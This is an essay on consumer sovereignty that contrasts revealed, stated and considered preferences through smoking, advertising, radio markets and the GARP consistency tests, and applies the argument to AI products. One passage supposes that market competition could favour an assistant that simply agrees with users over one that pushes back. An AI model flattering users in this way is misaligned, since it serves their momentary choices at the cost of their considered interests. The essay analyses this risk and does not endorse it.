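# Do Consumers Steer Markets? Revealed Preference, Addiction and User Choice over AI

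## What consumer sovereignty claims

Economists use "consumer sovereignty" to mean both that consumers decide what firms produce through what they buy and refuse to buy, and that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. In the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, Rothenberg finds much of the idea already in Adam Smith and credits the economist William Harold Hutt with coining the term in a 1936 book.

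Suppose a woman buys a pack of cigarettes every day and says she wishes she did not. The shop stocks her brand and nobody forces her to buy it, but has the market given her what she wants? Most American smokers are in her position. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a 2022 national survey for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Of the 28.8 million adults who smoked, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year. Only 8.8% had succeeded.

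Economists would say that her purchases show her *revealed preference*, which they infer from what a person chooses when she could have afforded something else. She could have bought lunch with the money she spent on cigarettes. Her *stated preference* is the one she reports when asked, as when she tells an interviewer that she wants to quit. Her *considered preference* is what she would choose after informed reflection, and it may differ from both. For example, after a long talk with a doctor, she might decide to give up the daily pack but keep one cigarette on Saturday nights.

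Someone who trusts what smokers buy over what they say can point out that it takes no effort to express a wish to quit. VanFrank and colleagues caution that respondents may have given answers that sound respectable. But trying to quit does take effort, and about half of smokers reported an attempt. Many eventually succeed, though the industry may have sold them cigarettes for years before they do. According to the CDC, 66.5% of Americans who had ever smoked had quit by 2021. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of US adults who smoke fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, and attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing social attitudes. The decline isn't clear evidence that buyers correct the market by themselves, because only some of these causes changed smokers' minds, while others changed the terms on which they could smoke.

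### Hutt's definition

In *Economists and the Public* (1936), the economist W. H. Hutt wrote that the consumer's social power lies in "his power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". He called the consumer sovereign as long as the consumer has not, as a citizen, handed that power over to political institutions. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, reads this as an ideal against which economists could measure whole economic systems.

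Under Hutt's ideal of consumer sovereignty, shoppers decide how much leather goes into boots and how much into handbags by buying some goods and not others. In a planned economy, officials make that decision. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) reprints Hutt's short version: "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys." A baker, for example, has to bake what her customers will buy, but she directs shoemakers when she buys shoes.

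This idea drew on an older comparison between buying and voting. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that every penny spent in a market carries a right to vote. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used the comparison to argue against socialists who held that capitalism meant rule by rich owners. Mises argued that an owner who ignores demand loses money, so "the lord of production is the consumer".

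Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare and based his case for giving buyers this power mainly on political and social stability. Desmarais-Tremblay puts more weight on liberty and tolerance, and adds that Hutt never assumed people always know what is best for them. Hutt thought that other people and the social setting shape a person's tastes. He deplored the taste of his own day, but concluded that a liberal has to tolerate tastes he disapproves of. A smoker who regrets her habit is therefore not a counterexample to Hutt's definition, because she still has the power to demand.

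Murray Rothbard, another defender of free markets, argued in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that Hutt wavered between treating consumers' sovereignty as a necessary fact and treating it as an ethical standard. Hutt counted a producer who keeps land or labour for her own enjoyment as a consumer of it, which makes it true by definition that consumption rules production. But he also condemned producers who hold back output to raise their prices, which treats consumers' sovereignty as an ideal that people can violate. Rothbard's objection seems right. We cannot learn from a claim that is true by definition whether the market in cigarettes or software serves its buyers, but we can test the narrower claim that firms change what they make when buyers change what they spend money on.

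### Steering production and judging welfare

That narrower statement is the *production sense* of consumer sovereignty. The *welfare sense* is the claim that a consumer is the best judge of what is good for her, so her choices are good evidence of it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stated the welfare sense plainly in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how to keep people's relationships with AI companions healthy. "People are smart," Zuckerberg answered. "They know what's valuable in their lives." He said that when an outsider thinks a habit is bad but the person who has it finds it valuable, the outsider is, in his experience, usually wrong. Patel leaned the same way but had a doubt about TikTok, whose users might not say they were happy with the time they spend on it. His doubt concerns a gap between revealed and stated preference, as in the smoker's case.

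In *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, Waldfogel (2005) observes that economists have held to the welfare sense more on theory than on evidence, and tests it directly. People got between 10% and 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts. This is decent evidence that people choose for themselves better than others choose for them, at least in a setting as simple as gift-giving. It is weaker evidence that they choose well, because the comparison is only with friends and relatives who are guessing. A smoker would presumably also choose cigarettes for herself better than a relative could, even if smoking is bad for her.

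Either sense can hold without the other. The cigarette market satisfies the production sense quite well, since a brand that smokers stop buying disappears, yet two-thirds of smokers want to quit. Rothenberg describes the reverse case, an economy in which a central authority decides what to produce according to its own goals and then sets whatever prices will sell all of it. Shoppers choose freely, and each may know exactly what suits her, but none has any say over what the factories make.

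Something similar can happen in an ordinary market. Rothenberg gives the example of a commercial television viewer who believes she votes for programmes by watching them. The sponsor pays for the programmes to sell its own product, so her viewing counts only to the extent that it goes with buying the sponsor's soap. Even if she is a good judge of television, she has much less influence over programming than she thinks.

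### From interest to product

People who invoke consumer sovereignty usually want both senses at once. They argue that markets make what people choose and people choose what is good for them, so markets make what is good for people. In the laissez-faire form of the argument, as Rothenberg sets it out, consumers know their own wants best and, after sensibly informing themselves, express those wants in what they buy. Competition and the profit motive then fit production to demand, so consumer sovereignty is greatest when the government doesn't interfere. Rothenberg denies that this is the official doctrine, because it mixes consumer sovereignty with separate principles such as freedom of choice. One could in theory satisfy consumers' wants without free choice, by surveying people and producing what they ask for.

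Apart from its conclusion about government, the argument is that a person's interest governs her choice, her choice governs a firm's revenue, and that revenue governs the product. Each of these links holds only under certain conditions.

Buyers need information and self-control to choose what is in their interest. Gathering information takes time and effort, so even a sensible buyer stops looking at some point. Rothenberg thinks "let the buyer beware" works tolerably where a buyer needs to know little, competition quickly drives out bad brands, and a mistake does small harm. Groceries often meet these conditions, though not when an ingredient is toxic. A dangerous operation meets them poorly, because the first mistake may be fatal. A patient usually gives up the choice to a doctor, which serves her interest as long as the doctor is really acting for her.

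Better information may not give people self-control. Rothenberg mentions drug addicts, who may know that their strongest want conflicts with everything else they care about and still be unable to resist it. Economists call the resulting cost an *internality*, meaning a cost that a person imposes on her future self and ignores when she chooses. A smoker imposes one when she lights up at thirty without considering her lungs at sixty. Her purchases alone do not show how much of her smoking comes from such neglect and how much from a trade-off she has weighed and accepted.

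A consumer's choices govern revenue only if she has real alternatives and money to spend. A smoker who changes brands moves revenue from one company to another, but the industry as a whole loses nothing until she quits. Unequal wealth weakens the comparison with voting, because a rich buyer has more votes than a poor one. In a 1932 letter that likened the market's verdict to the ballot box, Hutt acknowledged this but set aside "the complication of unequal distribution of wealth". He answered in his 1936 book that the goods poor people want often become cheaper to make as volume grows, so their numbers make up for how little each can spend. That is plausible for shoes and radios, but it helps much less where volume does not lower the cost, or where the people who need a product are both poor and few.

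Revenue gives users influence over a product only if they are the ones paying, which television viewers were not, and if the firm loses enough by ignoring them. Customers can press a firm in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman named *exit* and *voice*. Exit means leaving, such as cancelling one chatbot subscription and paying for a rival's. Voice means complaining to the firm or about it. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, a small group of devoted users begged the company to keep it. Cancellations reduce a firm's revenue but don't show what went wrong. Customers can explain the problem by complaining, but the firm can easily ignore them if they have nowhere else to go.

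One more condition, that the purchase must not do large harm to other people, applies to the chain as a whole. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who is not party to it, such as the smoke that the woman's colleague breathes. The colleague has no purchase to withhold, and the smoke would still harm them even if every link held for the smoker and the cigarette company. Rothenberg points out that consumer sovereignty contains no rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so settling such a case requires a further principle.

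### The claim applied to AI

In its modern version, the claim is that an AI company that does not give its customers what they want will lose them to one that does, so competition will keep AI products in line with people's wishes whatever the developers value. The Mises Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Consumer Sovereignty* goes further and argues that AI gives buyers more power, because it helps firms keep up with changing preferences. The article relies on a 2023 poll in which 73% of consumers saw potential for an effect on customer experience, but the poll measured expectations, which have little bearing on who steers production. If the general claim is true, competition would do much to improve *alignment*, meaning here the degree to which an AI system does what its users want and what serves their interests, and governments could concentrate on keeping the market open to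 rivals. If people's choices do not follow their interests, however, competition could make matters worse, since the firms that respond fastest would be supplying more of what people pick and later regret. Either way, the argument gives no reason to expect that AI products will serve people who are not customers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described an AI user much like the smoker. In a post of August 2025, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Altman wrote that heavy reliance on ChatGPT is fine if people are reaching their own goals and growing more satisfied with their lives over the years, but bad if they want to use it less and feel unable to. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as planning to "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes mean pushing back so that they get "what they really want". Here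 the seller is stating an intent to put users' considered preferences above their revealed ones. That intent may well be sincere, but a company that pushes back risks losing users who don't appreciate it to an assistant that simply agrees with them.

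## How spending directs production, and who forms the wants behind it

Firms can adjust to a change in demand without knowing why it happened. Suppose shoppers take to oat milk faster than expected. Shops sell out and compete for the remaining cartons, so the wholesale price rises from $3 to $4. A maker with costs of $2.80 a carton used to earn 20 cents on each and now earns $1.20. Existing makers add shifts, and a dairy firm converts one of its bottling lines. They all need oats, so farmers plant more. The extra supply pushes the price back down until oat milk is no more profitable than the other things these firms could make. Meanwhile, sales of cow's milk fall, and the dairies with the highest costs lose money and close.

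Mises made the strongest case for this mechanism in *Human Action*. He compared business owners to helmsmen who steer a ship under orders, writing that "The captain is the consumer." Consumers direct even companies that don't sell to them, because a factory that overpays for its supplies will lose out to one that doesn't. Mises allowed one exception, monopoly prices, where a seller earns more by holding back supply and charging more for each unit.

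Product failures are good evidence for Mises. Ford launched the Edsel in 1957 with a huge advertising campaign and dropped it two years later because too few people bought it. A company that controlled its market would not fail like this. But the Edsel shows only that buyers can refuse a car, not that they can give orders as a captain does. Someone at a firm has to think of the product first. The Mises Institute's *How Consumer Sovereignty and Entrepreneurship Work Together* points out that Mises himself saw entrepreneurs as the driving force of the economy. His two claims fit together if firms propose products and buyers accept or reject them. Buyers then choose only among products that some firm expected to be profitable, so even people who know exactly what they want, and never act against their own interests, can find that nobody makes it.

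### Richer buyers have more votes

A hypothetical factory can make either of two products at the same total cost. 900 people would each pay $2 for the first, and 100 people would each pay $30 for the second. The owner can take in $1,800 or $3,000, so she makes the second product, although nine times as many people want the first.

If someone could build another factory and run it for less than $1,800, the 900 would get their product too. They lose out only when capacity is scarce or when they cannot together cover the cost. Whether that is a bad result depends on why the 100 would pay so much. They may urgently need a medicine, in which case the price reflects a real difference in need. Or they may be rich, so that $30 matters less to them than $2 does to the others. The owner earns the same in both cases, so has no reason to find out which is true.

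Mises accepted that the rich cast more votes, but answered that in a pure market economy people become rich by serving consumers well and stay rich only by continuing to do so. On this view, consumers' earlier spending gave the rich their extra votes. This defends a company's founder better than it defends her heirs. The argument is also about who has earned the right to direct production, and even if it is correct, the 900 have no more influence than they had before. In the same way, people as a whole would have less influence over production if their share of all spending fell.

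### Tastes too rare to pay for a product

Mises thought the market treats minorities better than elections do, because "on the market no vote is cast in vain". Publishers print lyrical poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make special bread for the sick. They can serve these small groups because a small print run or batch is cheap. In *Preference Externalities* (1999), Waldfogel considers someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota. A restaurant has *fixed costs*, such as rent and a kitchen, which are the same however few people come, so the diner will go without unless enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too.

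Other customers can even cause a product to disappear. In a simplified version of Waldfogel's example, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the town can support one apple seller. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes, and the apple eaters get nothing, although they are as willing to pay for apples as before.

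Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, accept that a small group getting fewer products does not by itself show bias, and they give an example of what would. One group has 1,000 members and another has 500, and each group buys only products aimed at it. A product costs 100 to provide and earns 1 per customer. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, and each additional product brings in half as many new customers as the one before. Products aimed at the same group share its customers equally. The larger group gets four products and the smaller group gets one.

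The fourth product for the larger group has about 117 customers, but only 31 of them are new, because it takes the rest from the other three. A second product for the smaller group would bring in twice as many new customers at the same cost. No firm offers it, because two products sharing that group's customers would earn about 94 each. A planner who cared equally about everyone would move one product from the larger group to the smaller, but no firm can make money by doing so.

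These economists could measure the effect in American radio because a station costs the same to run however many people listen. Waldfogel compared 246 local markets in 1997. Stations with formats aimed at black listeners attracted 61% of black listeners and about 3% of white ones, so the two groups mostly wanted different programmes. Markets had 6.9 more black-targeted stations for each additional million black residents, and slightly fewer for each additional million white residents. Berry and colleagues later calculated that a planner would have to give white listeners two to three times the weight of black listeners to choose the stations that existed in 2005. They stress that high fixed costs and different tastes are enough to produce this result, without racial hostility from station owners.

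Defenders of markets have two good replies. *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* (Organizations and Markets, 2007) objects to comparing the market with the tyranny of a political majority. Someone who wants a blue tie and finds only red ones on sale can keep his money, whereas a taxpayer has to pay for the red tie anyway. The other reply is that technology can enlarge the market. *The Tyranny of the Market* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) finds Waldfogel too pessimistic and points to satellite radio, which can combine small audiences from many thinly populated areas. Waldfogel had raised the same possibility in 1999. A product that adapts to each user could go further. But a larger market helps only those whose tastes are common in it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Waldfogel gave the example of Hollywood, which turned towards action films because they export well, leaving Americans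 who preferred films with more dialogue worse off.

### The customer on the point of leaving

A product can sell well and still suit most of its buyers badly. Suppose a company with no close rival sells an app to 100 people for $10 a month. Forty love it and would pay up to $15. The other sixty would leave if the price rose at all. The company earns $1,000 a month at $10 and would earn $600 at $15, so it keeps the lower price.

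Its engineers then propose an improvement that would cost $100 a month. Each of the forty would value it at $5, and the sixty would not care about it. The improvement would be worth $200 to users, but the company would gain nothing from it because it would still have to charge $10 to keep the sixty.

Now suppose the engineers propose notifications that cost nothing to add. Each of the sixty would pay $1 more for the app with notifications, while it would be worth $2 less to each of the forty. The company can raise its price to $11 without losing anyone, because the forty still value the app at $13. Its revenue rises by $100, even though the forty lose $80 of value in total and the sixty gain only $60.

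Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced this kind of failure to information missing from prices. A firm can see from its sales how customers who are about to leave respond to a change in quality, but its price doesn't show how much quality matters to the customers who would have stayed anyway.

The problem is smaller when a company can sell more than one version. If it offered the improved app for just under $15 and kept the basic one at $10, the forty would buy the better version and the improvement would easily pay for itself. A rival could also build an app for the forty if their payments covered its fixed costs.

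### When advertisers pay

Rothenberg's television viewer, whose watching counted only if she bought the sponsor's soap, has even less influence than the app's loyal users. Viewers affect what a station shows because it needs an audience, but someone who adores a programme may be worth the same to an advertiser as someone who half-watches it while ironing. Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001), in *Race and radio*, point out that a programme can therefore go unmade even if it is worth more to listeners than it costs, because the advertising revenue would not cover the cost.

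Advertising revenue may be a poor measure of what television is worth to its viewers. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) puts American spending on television advertising at $66 billion in 2019 and cites estimates implying that consumers would pay $135 billion a year to avoid losing television. The comparison is rough, since many viewers also pay for subscriptions.

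Higher advertising revenue does not necessarily lead to better content either. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a platform that chooses both the quality of its content and which users to serve. When advertisements become more profitable, the platform wants to reach more people, including those who would pay little for the content. To attract them, it has to offer cheap terms that keener users can also take. The platform loses more revenue this way when its content is better, so it invests less in quality. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions. More people also get the content, which is a real benefit.

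### Galbraith and Hayek on where wants come from

The argument so far assumes that people's wants are fixed before any firm tries to meet them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith rejected that assumption in his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*. If producers shape what people want, then the consumer spending that directs production partly reflects the producers' own aims.

In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) argued that even silly wants can be worth satisfying. If demons attacked a man every morning and gave him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, there would be every reason to help him find these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy his passion only stirred them up, he might ask whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

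Galbraith thought rich societies were in the second position. He argued that wants grow passively when people see what their neighbours have, and that firms create them actively through advertising. He called this the *dependence effect*, because wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. Since a hungry man needs no advertisement to want food, Galbraith inferred that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent. He concluded that economists could no longer assume people are better off when a society produces more.

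The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex were innate. But nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, and a taste for Jane Austen often comes from a teacher. If wants were unimportant because production creates them, literature and the other arts would be worth very little. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* applies the same argument to Apple. Jobs said in 1998 that people often "don't know what they want until you show it to them", and Apple's products did create the demand for them.

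Hayek is right that where a want came from does not settle what it is worth, but Galbraith has a point about how to count the benefit of satisfying it. Suppose an advertisement makes a man ashamed of his breath, which he had never thought about before. He buys mouthwash and the shame goes away, so he is back where he started, except that he has paid for the mouthwash. A pupil who learns to love Jane Austen gains a pleasure she did not have before. Both acquired a want from someone else and then satisfied it, but only the pupil is better off for having acquired it. We could ask people, after informed reflection, whether they are glad to have a want. A smoker who wishes she could quit would presumably say no.

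Hayek also objected that Galbraith blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to persuade people, but so do its rivals, and neighbours and habits also influence what people want, so no single firm can decide what a particular consumer will want. Hayek conceded that if producers could deliberately determine a particular consumer's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

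This answers the charge that companies like Ford or Apple can create demand at will, and Ford's failure to sell the Edsel supports it. It is less convincing about what all advertisers have in common. Makers of cars, clothes and kitchens compete with one another, but they all encourage people to buy things, and hardly anyone advertises free activities such as an afternoon in the park. Hayek treated the combined effect of advertisers as just one part of the culture that shapes people. Argument alone cannot settle how large that part is, and it may differ for products that adapt to each user.

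### How far advertising moves demand

Firms tend to advertise where and when they expect to sell a lot, so a simple comparison of advertising and sales overstates the effect of advertising. To deal with this, Shapiro and colleagues made use of how airtime is sold on American television. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs depend partly on chance. The researchers combined advertising records with sales from more than 12,000 shops between 2010 and 2014. For each of 288 consumer brands, they tested whether extra advertising in a shop's area raised the shop's sales above their usual level for the time of year. They got almost the same answer when they compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets.

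The effects were small. For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.14%, including later purchases. A 10% price cut would have raised sales by roughly 16%. For two-thirds of the brands, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the effect of advertising from zero. Assuming a typical profit margin, the median brand lost 88 cents of every dollar it spent on an average week's advertising.

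These results are strong evidence against the idea that a detergent company can create demand for its product whenever it likes. They also challenge Mises's view that the slightest deviation from consumers' orders would cut into a firm's profits and so correct itself. Most of these firms apparently wasted money on advertising year after year, and a firm corrects its losses only if its managers can see what is causing them. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may have overestimated what advertising does, or feared for their careers if someone showed that it didn't work.

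The study covers established brands, so it provides little evidence about new products, which people may need advertising to discover. Advertising may also have been more effective in Galbraith's day. In 1980s experiments that randomly varied the advertisements households saw, the average effect for established products was about twice as large. And because the study tracks week-to-week changes, it cannot measure how decades of advertising have affected a brand's reputation or people's interest in buying things at all.

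Aspirin prices suggest how much a reputation can be worth. In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied who pays the extra by matching American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the main shopper's occupation and knowledge. The average household chose a national brand for 26% of its headache remedies, while pharmacists did so 9% of the time.

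Pharmacists might differ from other people in income or in where they shop, so the researchers compared similar households buying from the same chain, in the same area and at the same time. Most of the gap remained. It was also sizable among people who no longer worked in the field, which makes free samples an unlikely explanation. Chefs showed a similar pattern, buying store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average consumer. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2% on average. For most groceries, even experts seem to think the national brand is worth paying for.

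The researchers estimated that if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do, the national brands' profits on these remedies, before fixed costs, would fall by half. That estimate depends on their model of the market. It also assumes that a branded pill does no more for an ordinary buyer than for a pharmacist, which may be false if believing in Bayer makes it work better. Still, a large part of these brands' revenue seems to come from buyers who don't know that the cheaper pill is equivalent. These buyers already wanted to get rid of a headache, and Bayer only needed them to believe that its tablets would do this better. We can't separate that belief from what they want by looking at sales records.

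## What a choice reveals about a preference

Sales records can show whether one person's purchases are consistent with each other. In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson based a theory of demand on this consistency. Economists of the time explained purchases by *utility*, originally a name for the satisfaction that goods give. Sakai (2022) recounts in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference* that they had already adopted a weaker version, in which utility only ranks goods from better to worse. Samuelson wanted to start from purchases instead. His rule was that if a buyer chooses basket A when she could afford basket B, she should not choose B on another day when she could afford A.

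### Testing purchases for contradictions

Suppose apples cost $1 each and loaves of bread cost $2. A shopper buys two apples and four loaves for $10. A month later apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys four apples and two loaves, again for $10.

On each visit, she could have bought the other visit's basket for only $8. The first time, she turned down the apple-heavy basket even though it would have left her $2 for more food, so she seems to prefer the bread-heavy one. The second time, she did the reverse. If she always likes having more food, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both choices.

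The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends Samuelson's rule to chains of choices. If a buyer picks A when she could have afforded B, and picks B when she could have afforded C, she indirectly reveals a preference for A over C. She violates the axiom if she then picks C when A would have cost less. Formally, let p·x be the cost of basket x at prices p. A buyer who picks x at prices p directly reveals a preference for x over y if p·x ≥ p·y. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y, GARP requires that x cost at least as much as y at the prices where she picked y.

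The GARP test uses only a finite list of prices and the quantities someone bought at them. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the list satisfies GARP exactly when there is some way of scoring baskets, with more always scoring higher, under which the buyer chose the best basket she could afford every time. Economists call this scoring a utility function. The theorem doesn't show that she had it in her head, and many different utility functions may fit the same purchases.

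Since a single contradiction is enough to fail, Afriat later added the *critical cost efficiency index*, which measures how badly someone fails by how far all of their budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. If we cut the shopper's $10 budgets to $9, she could still have bought the other basket and had money left over. At $8 she could have bought it with nothing left over, so the strict contradiction disappears and her score is 0.8. A score of 1 means no shrinking is needed.

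One can also think of the missing fifth as money that a trader could take from her. He could buy the bread-heavy basket for $8 at the second month's prices and sell it to her for $10 at the first month's. He could then buy the other basket at the first month's prices and sell it to her at the second month's. He would make $4 out of the $20 she spends.

But a low score doesn't necessarily mean the shopper made a mistake. In the second month, the shopper may have had a guest who loves apples. The test assumes that tastes stay the same, so it can't distinguish a change of taste from confusion.

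A high score can also mean little. If a shopper's income doubles while prices stay the same, and she spends all of it both times, she passes the test whatever she buys, because she could not have afforded the second basket on the first visit. Researchers therefore compare people's scores with the scores random choices would get on the same budgets.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision. Only one account would pay out, with equal chances for each, and participants received real money for one decision picked at random.

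The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions in a typical person's choices. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above those with low incomes, and old participants scored 5.1 points below young ones. Among households with similar income and education, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency had 15–19% more wealth on average. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions.

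More recent work casts doubt on how general that ability is. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and also scored the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But someone who scored well in one was no more likely than anyone else to score well in the other.

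The supermarket score is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers randomly shuffled each customer's monthly splits between meat and vegetables across months and checked whether the real order was more consistent than the shuffled ones. It clearly was for only 23% of customers, compared with 77% in the experiment. Perhaps many shoppers split their food money in much the same way every month, which would give a high score in almost any order. If so, the score reflects routine more than a careful response to prices.

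### A perfect score for an addict

A hypothetical smoker has $16 a day. She buys one pack of cigarettes every day, whatever it costs, and spends the rest on food. When a pack costs $8 she buys $8 worth of food, and when it costs $10 she buys $6 worth. Her baskets differ only in the amount of food, and on days when she bought less, she could not have afforded the pack and the larger meal. Her purchases therefore never contradict each other, and she scores 1 whether she loves smoking or has spent years trying to stop.

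Now suppose the price of a pack falls from $8 to $7 and she quits on the same day, spending all $16 on food. She could have bought $16 worth of food at the old price too, but she chose a pack and $8 worth of food instead. She can still afford that basket, with a dollar to spare, so choosing only food now contradicts her earlier choice. She fails the test even though most smokers say they want to quit.

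In the Dutch experiment, too, consistent choices can be poor ones. Someone who puts every point into the first account in every round gets a perfect consistency score. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so in many rounds she is putting all her points where they earn less, which is hard to defend whatever she thinks about risk. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They regard consistency as necessary for a good decision, but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong, since a smoker who quits may be making a good decision that is inconsistent with her earlier ones.

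### Sen's objection to a single ranking

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the idea that we can learn everything we might want to know about a person from their choices. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that economists exaggerated the difficulty of learning about preferences through introspection and conversation, and underestimated the difficulty of learning about them from behaviour. The axioms of revealed preference look sensible only because we already think of choices as expressing preferences. If we knew nothing about a shopper's reasons, we would have no grounds for expecting her to be consistent.

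In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen criticised economists for giving each person one preference ranking and using it to describe her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace the argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Suppose a man stops buying a brand of shirts because its factory mistreats workers. If the thought of the factory upsets him, he acts partly from sympathy, and avoiding the brand makes him feel better. If he would be happier wearing the shirts but thinks it wrong to buy them, he acts from commitment, and his choice leaves him worse off by his own judgment. The smoker who wants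 to quit also chooses something that is bad for her, but unlike him, she regrets it. A sales record shows only that she bought cigarettes and he didn't buy the shirts.

Reasonable people can be inconsistent too. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a guest who is offered fruit after dinner. She takes nothing if only one apple is left in the bowl, but takes one if there are two. Adding an apple she does not eat reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, yet her behaviour makes sense because it would be rude to take the last one.

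Defenders of revealed preference can answer that economics doesn't need to know any of this. If "preference" is just a name for a pattern in someone's choices, we can predict what she will buy without asking why. That is enough for a shop planning next month's orders. But the statement that people choose what they prefer is then true by definition, so it gives no reason to think that they choose what is good for them. Philosophers still disagree about the theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) sets out three recent strategies for rehabilitating it and rejects all of them.

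### When circumstances change the choice

Even a critic of revealed preference would usually accept that a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla likes chocolate better. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) use this example in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, then give five warning signs that a choice may not match a person's real interests. They illustrate most of these signs with retirement savings.

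People often make no active choice. When new employees at four American companies had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Most of these employees can't have had a firm preference about joining, since changing the default was enough to change whether they joined.

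Complexity also affects choices. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds in a company's plan. When two firms let employees join by accepting a single ready-made option, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the old options remained available.

Lack of experience is another sign that a choice may not reflect a preference. New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a person a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Presumably they learned to avoid the fee, and their preferences didn't change. Most people learn from a late fee within weeks, but a worker who saves too little may not find out until retirement, when it is too late to start again.

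Marketing can get people to pay more for the same thing. Funds that track the same index of 500 American shares differ about tenfold in their fees, and differences in service do not explain the range. People may also plan one thing for next month and do another when it arrives, revealing two conflicting preferences about the same act. Economists have built models of self-control based on this conflict.

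These reasons for suspicion don't prove that any particular choice was wrong. An employee who accepts the default might have thought about it and agreed. The same reasons also apply to a great many purchases, since most products are marketed and many have delayed consequences.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a rule for judging welfare when choices conflict. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule ignores circumstances that affect her choice but should not matter to someone evaluating the result, such as the default, the order of the options or the time at which she decides. It gives the same answers as ordinary revealed preference when her choices are consistent, and does not rank options when her choices between them conflict.

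The rule has several attractions. An evaluator using it never concludes that a person would have been better off with something other than what she chose, unless the evaluator has first excluded that choice from consideration. Its rankings also cannot run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, however erratic her behaviour. And it still ranks some options below others. If a smoker always takes the cheaper of two identical packs when she sees both prices, then under the rule the cheaper pack is better for her.

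But it cannot determine whether she should smoke, because on Sunday she would choose a Monday without cigarettes, and on Monday she lights one. It also cannot determine whether an employee should join a savings plan if she joins under one default and stays out under the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their comparisons may be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely, so that very large sets of options all count as best.

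This caution also explains a surprising theorem. Bernheim and Rangel prove that competitive markets are efficient for almost any consumer behaviour, including all the anomalies psychologists have documented, as long as firms maximise profits and ordinary market failures are absent. The theorem is a weaker defence of consumer sovereignty than it sounds, because "efficient" here means that there is no feasible alternative that every person would unambiguously choose over the market's outcome. The more inconsistent each person's choices are, the harder it is for any alternative to meet that standard, so the market more easily counts as efficient.

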